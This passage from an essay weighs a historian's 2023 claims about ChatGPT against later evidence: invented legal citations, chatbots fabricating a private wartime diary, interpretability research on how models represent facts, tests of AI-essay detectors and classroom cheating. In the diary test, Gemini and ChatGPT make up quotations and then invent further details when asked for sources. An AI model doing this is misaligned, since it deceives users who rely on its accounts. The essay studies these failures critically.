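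Courts have kept finding invented cases in lawyers' filings. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of decisions about AI-invented material held more than 500 by November 2025. The count shows that fabricated citations remained common long after search-connected models became available, but it isn't an error rate, because it depends on how many people use these tools and how many get caught.

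Historians have reported similar trouble with little-known primary sources. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, describes a test with the wartime diary of Setsuko S., a Japanese schoolgirl. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online. Sand teaches one paragraph of it, in which Setsuko reacts to newspaper reports of civilian suicides on the island of Saipan in 1944. She was in the Japanese countryside at the time, going to school and working in an aircraft factory.

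Sand asked three chatbots what she had written about Saipan. Google's Gemini Pro wrongly described her as a typist on the island and gave her diary an opening line taken from a Japanese soldier's diary. ChatGPT made up direct quotations. When Sand asked these two for their sources, both added more invented details. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no widely known or verifiable record of such a diary.

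None of the three could have given the contents of the diary, so the test measured whether they would say so. DeepSeek is the same kind of program as the other two and did not invent anything, which counts against Sand's conclusion that invention is fundamental to the design of these programs. One question per chatbot can't show how often they fail, but it shows that two of the most widely used products could still fabricate a primary source in 2026. Both produced the most clichéd version of the diary, with Setsuko in the middle of the battle, because most English writing that links Japan with Saipan is about that battle.

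Research on the sketchbook also depended on a diary that was not online. In that case, the model found a footnote about the diary and recommended reading it. The results may differ because of the model, the amount of searching or the question, since Humphries asked for an investigation and Sand for a summary.

The same chatbot can also give both accurate and false answers about one subject. In *The Presence of Absence* (2026), Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. It gave the publisher, Julius Streicher, as the author, then cited a mention of the book in Goebbels's diary, which Waddington checked and found to be real. In a later session, its answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. Waddington uses these tools regularly and credits them with leading her to Japanese foreign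 ministry records she hadn't known about. But she caught the errors only because she already knew the subject, and a student would probably have missed them.

### New conclusions

Devereaux said that ChatGPT could only remix existing text, so it could never reach a new conclusion. As a rule about language models, that claim now has a clear counterexample in mathematics. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts the proof, but as Humphries notes, human experts do not yet understand it.

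The proof builds on earlier results, as every proof does, but nobody had put these together before. Even if this counts as remixing known mathematics, as a sceptic could argue, it shows that remixing can produce new knowledge.

It is less clear that success in mathematics will carry over to history. A proof checker can verify whether a model's attempt worked, so developers can have the model make a huge number of attempts and train it on the ones that succeed. No program can check an essay on why Rome beat Carthage in this way. The Polish essay marks suggest that a model trained on examiners' scores instead might learn to write fluently but get almost no reward for arguing the right side.

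Some parts of historical work can be checked, however. Humphries also had GPT-6.2 Astra correct an 8,002-row transcription of an old merchant's account book. The model tested whether the quantities, prices and totals agreed, and went back to the 353 page images to fix mistakes. The sketchbook could be checked against the diary. Humphries points out that mathematicians and programmers too dismissed the first AI successes in their fields as untypical, and that AI then solved harder problems. He concedes that the same isn't guaranteed to happen in the humanities. The evidence so far supports him on finding, dating and attributing sources, but much less of it concerns interpretation.

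### What a model represents

Devereaux's deeper claim was that a language model stores only how words occur together and contains no facts. Researchers at Anthropic examined this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an interpretability study of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model out of "features", units that each tend to become active for one recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer, then altered those features in the real model to see whether the answer changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

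In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt never mentioned Texas, so the model had worked out and used an intermediate fact. It could not have done this with only a list of words that often appear near "Dallas".

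The same study offers a partial explanation for invented sources. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. This can happen even when the model has little information beyond the name, and it then guesses. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. So this model had a crude version of the sense of reliability that Devereaux said was missing, though it sometimes failed.

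The researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those were short. The study also doesn't refute Devereaux's point about referents, because the model learned its Texas features from data rather than from direct experience of Texas. Nor does it settle whether using a fact correctly amounts to knowing it. But the Dallas experiment is hard to reconcile with his claim that the program holds no facts.

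### A new machine, or the old one extended

Whether Devereaux was right that essays would need an entirely new machine depends partly on whether a reasoning model with search counts as one.

The case for calling later models new starts with the two abilities Devereaux found missing in ChatGPT, observation and analysis. Search gives a model something to observe. Training on problems with checkable answers rewards it for being right, whereas human-feedback training rewarded answers that people liked. A system that looks for evidence and has been trained to give correct answers differs from the earlier chatbot in the ways Devereaux cared about, even if the two share many parts. On this view, he was right about what was missing and wrong only about how soon engineers would add it.

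The case for calling it an extension rests on how engineers built it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, is an old stage, and OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning on InstructGPT in 2022. The models still write one token at a time, and they improved without anyone first discovering what a mind is. Devereaux had compared such improvements to upgrading a can-opener, but a series of them produced a program that could research a sketchbook.

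The second reading fits the record better. The language model is still at the centre of the system, and Devereaux had expected it to be a dead end for this purpose. On the first reading, his sentence about a new machine could still be true, but it would have been a poor guide for anyone who read it in 2023. *Toolformer* had already shown a model learning to use a search engine in the month he published the post, and OpenAI announced its first browsing tool for ChatGPT less than five weeks after the post.

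## Classrooms since 2023, and what Devereaux has said since

Devereaux's claims about teaching could hold up however capable language models became. He expected careful assignments to deter most cheating and attentive graders to catch the rest. He also argued that a teacher can keep a disruptive technology out of the classroom, as he already did with laptops, even though a business can't keep one out of its market. No later statement by Devereaux on AI has turned up, so this section tests his claims from February 2023.

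### Assignments that ChatGPT was meant to fail

In April 2023 Jim Clifford, a historian at the University of Saskatchewan, tried to write a take-home exam that ChatGPT could not answer. In one question, he used details from his lectures that he believed were not online, asking why Henry Trimen, who ran the botanic gardens in Ceylon, criticised J. E. Howard's part in introducing cinchona, the tree that yields the malaria drug quinine. GPT-4 correctly answered that Trimen thought Howard's approach unscientific. In *Did ChatGPT-4 attend my lecture?*, Clifford judged the answer good enough for an excellent grade despite some muddled details.

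Devereaux had written that ChatGPT could not analyse a primary source unless its training text already contained many analyses of it. Clifford knew of little or no published analysis of this topic, and suspected that GPT-4 had drawn on digitised nineteenth-century journals. On other attempts, GPT-4 made up details about Howard. Clifford switched to asking which three decades mattered most in British industrialisation "according to what we learned in this class". He expected only a dull guess from a program that had not taken the class. Current models can read lecture notes that a student gives them, so the wording no longer offers that protection.

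In the summer of 2024, David Head, a historian at the University of Central Florida, taught an online course of 100 students. He assigned short essays that asked them to analyse and interpret sources rather than write platitudes. In *Crushed by AI, Reborn Teaching with New Purpose*, Head (2025) describes paper after paper with flawless grammar, five paragraphs and a "bloodless tone", about 20% longer than usual. He ran his questions through ChatGPT and found that its answers resembled the papers.

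Head then rewrote every prompt to ask for a personal view supported by the assigned reading. One asked whether the student would have joined in tarring and feathering a British official. Head reports only marginal improvements. Prompts with invented scenarios, such as advising a fiancé who has been challenged to a duel in 1835, looked especially easy to cheat on because AI readily writes fiction. The best papers drew on the student's own life, but Head could not tell how many students had used AI at some point.

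Asking students about very recent work in the field did not keep them from using AI either. Berg (2025) did this on the take-home finals for her large philosophy course and concluded, in *Why Even Basic A.I. Use Is So Bad for Students*, that over half the students had used AI against her explicit policy.

Models took longer to meet Devereaux's demand for proper citation. Humphries (2026) reports in *No more muddling through* that the best models of autumn 2025 still invented quotations and could not cite page numbers, even when he gave them the PDFs. Before the autumn 2026 term, he gave Anthropic's Fable 5 an old assignment from his First World War course and told it little more than to complete it. The model chose shell shock in the Canadian forces as its topic, searched for sources, wrote a proposal and bibliography, and produced a 12- to 15-page paper. Humphries checked the block quotations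 and a sample of the page numbers, found them all correct, and graded the paper A to A+.

Humphries had made the task easier by supplying six books he had written or edited, and he found the prose dull and the findings "pretty boilerplate". But the paper met the requirements that Devereaux had expected to make cheating hardly worth the effort. Cost remains a barrier, since the best agents need subscriptions of $100 to $200 a month. Humphries concludes that the traditional research paper no longer works as a way of telling students apart.

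Changing the format hasn't solved the problem. In *How Do We Talk about LLMs?*, Clifford (2026) recalls replacing his research essay with a digital map project two years earlier. He thought students would learn something from making the map even if they used AI. An AI agent working in a web browser can now build the whole map. He spent part of August rebuilding the course for the third time, and still worries about what students lost when he dropped the essay.

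### Whether graders notice

Devereaux wrote that ChatGPT's work was "pretty easy to spot once you know how to look" for its limitations. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary markers without their knowledge. In the summer of 2023, the researchers created accounts for 33 fake students at the University of Reading and submitted 63 unedited GPT-4 scripts to five take-home psychology exams. Some scripts contained four short answers and others a single essay.

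The markers flagged 4 of the 63 scripts and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. They flagged none of the 17 essays. The unflagged AI scripts scored on average about five percentage points higher than the students' work, which is half a British degree class. They scored lower than the students' work in only one module, a final-year one with just three AI scripts. Some of the students may have used AI too, so the comparison may not be purely between human and AI work.

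Devereaux had told teachers to demand full citations and check them, but these exams did not require a reference list. He had also singled out closed-book essay tests taken online as a format in trouble, and Reading's exams were similar, though open-book. The markers knew about ChatGPT and had been told to look for answers that seemed too good to be true and citations that didn't match the claims, but this guidance rarely helped.

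Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, got a very different result. They paid freelancers to judge 300 short nonfiction articles, half from American publications and half written by AI to match them in topic and length. Four readers who seldom or never used language models for writing did little better than chance, and mistook about half the human articles for AI writing. The researchers also found five readers who frequently used the models for writing and editing. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, and it stayed accurate when the researchers had the AI text paraphrased or rewritten to sound more human.

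The five experts knew that they were looking for AI text, and they had to write a paragraph explaining each decision. A marker at Reading was grading psychology scripts, about one in twenty of which was AI-written. Devereaux recommended looking for factual errors and fake sources, but the experts mostly noticed overused words such as "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions.

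No grader can put each essay to a vote of five experts. Individually, the experts caught 59% to 97% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 1% to 12% of the human ones. One of them missed all 30 AI articles in the last and hardest round. Suppose 50 essays in a pile of 1,000 are machine-written, roughly the proportion at Reading. A single reader who performed like the average expert in the first round would catch about 46 of them, but would also wrongly suspect about 31 of the human-written ones.

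Admissions officers fall between the two groups. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had five officers at an American master's programme rate up to 100 application essays each, half of them probably AI-written according to detection software. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would find the AI one more suspicious about 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Among the essays they thought were more likely AI than human, the software classified about a third as not AI-written. The officers also gave lower scores to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had really written them. An honest writer can therefore get a lower score because of a mistaken suspicion, without being accused.

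### Detection software

AI detectors were poor in 2023, as Devereaux said. Scarfe and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew its own detector, which had caught only 26% of AI-written text. In a test from that year described in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average fell to 11.6%. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* explains that many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI writing, and people writing carefully in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words.

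The best detectors have since become much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that only one of the tools it tested, the commercial product Pangram, could keep false accusations to 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy. The choice of detector matters a great deal, since open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's brief on the study (2025).

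The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. The human passages came from well-known writers and predated ChatGPT. Three recent models wrote the AI passages. Each model read five samples of an author's work and wrote a new piece in the same style, then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a basic prompt.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Basic AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
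|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, and results from professional authors may not hold for students. The admissions study helps because its writers were ordinary applicants. GPTZero flagged virtually none of those who applied in the three cycles before ChatGPT could have helped them, and Isley and colleagues found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

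Devereaux was right that detectors would improve. He expected AI developers and search companies to have the motive to improve them, but the leading detectors in these tests came from companies that specialise in detection.

Detectors are much less useful when a student has had only some help. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) points out that a single score does not separate an essay written entirely by AI from one that AI has polished, and many courses allow polishing. Human editing can also change the score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores and others gave them lower ones, but the changes were large enough to matter in practice for only seven detectors.

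The threat of detection doesn't stop everyone either. Joseph Reagle, a university teacher, warned students who had handed in AI work that he would check their next assignments with Pangram. He reports that they continued anyway (Reagle 2026). One seems to have edited the text until it passed, but left in a stock AI phrase that Reagle recognised. He believes at least half of his students were using AI inappropriately in autumn 2026. In the admissions study, 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written, although all of them had signed a statement that they had not used AI.

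### What students lose, and what they might gain

Devereaux's comparison of essays to practice nails does not depend on how good the machine is, because a student who hands in an excellent AI essay has practised no more than one who hands in a bad one. It is harder to say how much this harms students' abilities. A Stanford review quoted by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, called research on AI's effects in schools "still extremely limited". The repository behind the review held more than 800 papers by October 2025.

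The usual reply to Devereaux is to compare ChatGPT to a calculator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it "a calculator for words", a phrase discussed in *What Happened When I Tried to Replace Myself with ChatGPT*. Devereaux's main answer was that ChatGPT could not do the thinking, which Humphries's A-grade paper considerably weakens. In a footnote to *Collections*, Devereaux added that mental arithmetic had been hard for him to learn and was still useful for working out a tip or comparing the price of soda in packs of 12 and 24. Humphries's paper doesn't weaken that point, because a skill can be worth having even when a machine has it too.

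In the same post, Devereaux wrote that ChatGPT was not like the spinning jenny, which made most training in hand spinning obsolete, because ChatGPT could not do the core tasks that essays train. This implies that the case for the essay would be weaker if a machine could do those tasks, and Humphries argues that machines now can. Most history students go into jobs where they find and summarise information, and he asks what their skills will be worth to employers once software can do the same work. One answer is that somebody still has to judge the software's output, as Waddington did when she caught ChatGPT's errors about a book she already knew.

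Krause's *I'm a College Professor Too; I'll Take Joe Cruz's Bait* summarises a more basic challenge from the philosopher Joe Cruz, who doubts that writing is the best way to learn to think, a belief he traces to a teaching movement of the 1970s. This challenge applies less to Devereaux than it might seem to, because he wanted students to form ideas and support them with evidence, and said they would often do so in speech.

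Some historians think AI can help with this. Active History's *On Generative AI in the Classroom* (2025), which opposes using AI to replace thinking and writing, describes a podcast in which three of seven historians were enthusiastic about AI. The article quotes one scholar's hopes for students who "have ideas" that are not yet "fully formed". Devereaux would probably answer that forming the idea is the exercise. His objection has less force against the writing course Tiku describes in *These teachers fight AI cheating with classes*, because the students still have to make the arguments themselves. They take part in a simulated school board meeting about banning books and argue with chatbots that have names like the Confrontational Parent. The instructor can read both sides of the conversation.

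Devereaux's complaint that students who use ChatGPT have "simply cheated themselves" leaves out the effect on their classmates. Humphries's students told him it felt futile to work honestly in competitive programmes while others used AI and beat them by a wide margin. Many of those programmes grade on a curve, so one student's AI essay can lower another student's grade.

### Back to the exam room

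Many teachers have turned to the in-class essay, Devereaux's remedy for courses taught in person. Gecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press that take-home tests and essays were "becoming obsolete", and that high school and college educators compared assigning writing outside class to asking students to cheat. Fox News reported that demand for blue books, the booklets American students use for handwritten exams, had surged over two years at Texas A&M, the University of Florida and UC Berkeley.

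In Britain, Glasgow has announced a return to in-person exams, according to *The Death of the University Degree* (Hendrick, 2026). Hendrick also cites an investigation by *The Times* into the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities. It found that the number of undergraduates disciplined for misusing AI at these universities rose from roughly 700 to more than 2,000 in one academic year. Better detection or stricter enforcement could explain part of that rise.

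These reports show the direction of change, but not how many courses have changed. Some departments have resisted it. An article from the American Historical Association (2026) describes a meeting at the University of Puget Sound on whether the big research paper was dead. The history department said the paper "wasn't dead yet", and its majors still write a senior thesis.

Supervision also has limits. Times Higher Education's *In-person classes aren’t safe from the AI cheating boom* (2026) reports that one professor was surprised at how easily students could use technology to cheat on class participation and even on some exams. Students who write an essay in an hour or two also have no time to search a library, follow up footnotes or change their minds. The essay can test whether they can organise evidence and make an argument, but it gives them little practice in research, which Devereaux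 put first among the steps of writing an essay. Humphries thinks in-class essays still have a place, but says he would have hated history if he had had to write all his papers that way.

Humphries would rather have teachers watch students work, in seminars, in conversation and over several drafts. This would also improve on Devereaux's proposed safeguard, that honest students could show what they had read and where each fact came from. An agent can now produce the notes, proposal and bibliography along with the paper, but it can't answer questions for a student sitting in the teacher's office. Teaching this way needs smaller classes and more hours with students, which Humphries says few programmes can provide. Devereaux had assumed that universities could afford careful grading, given how much students pay.
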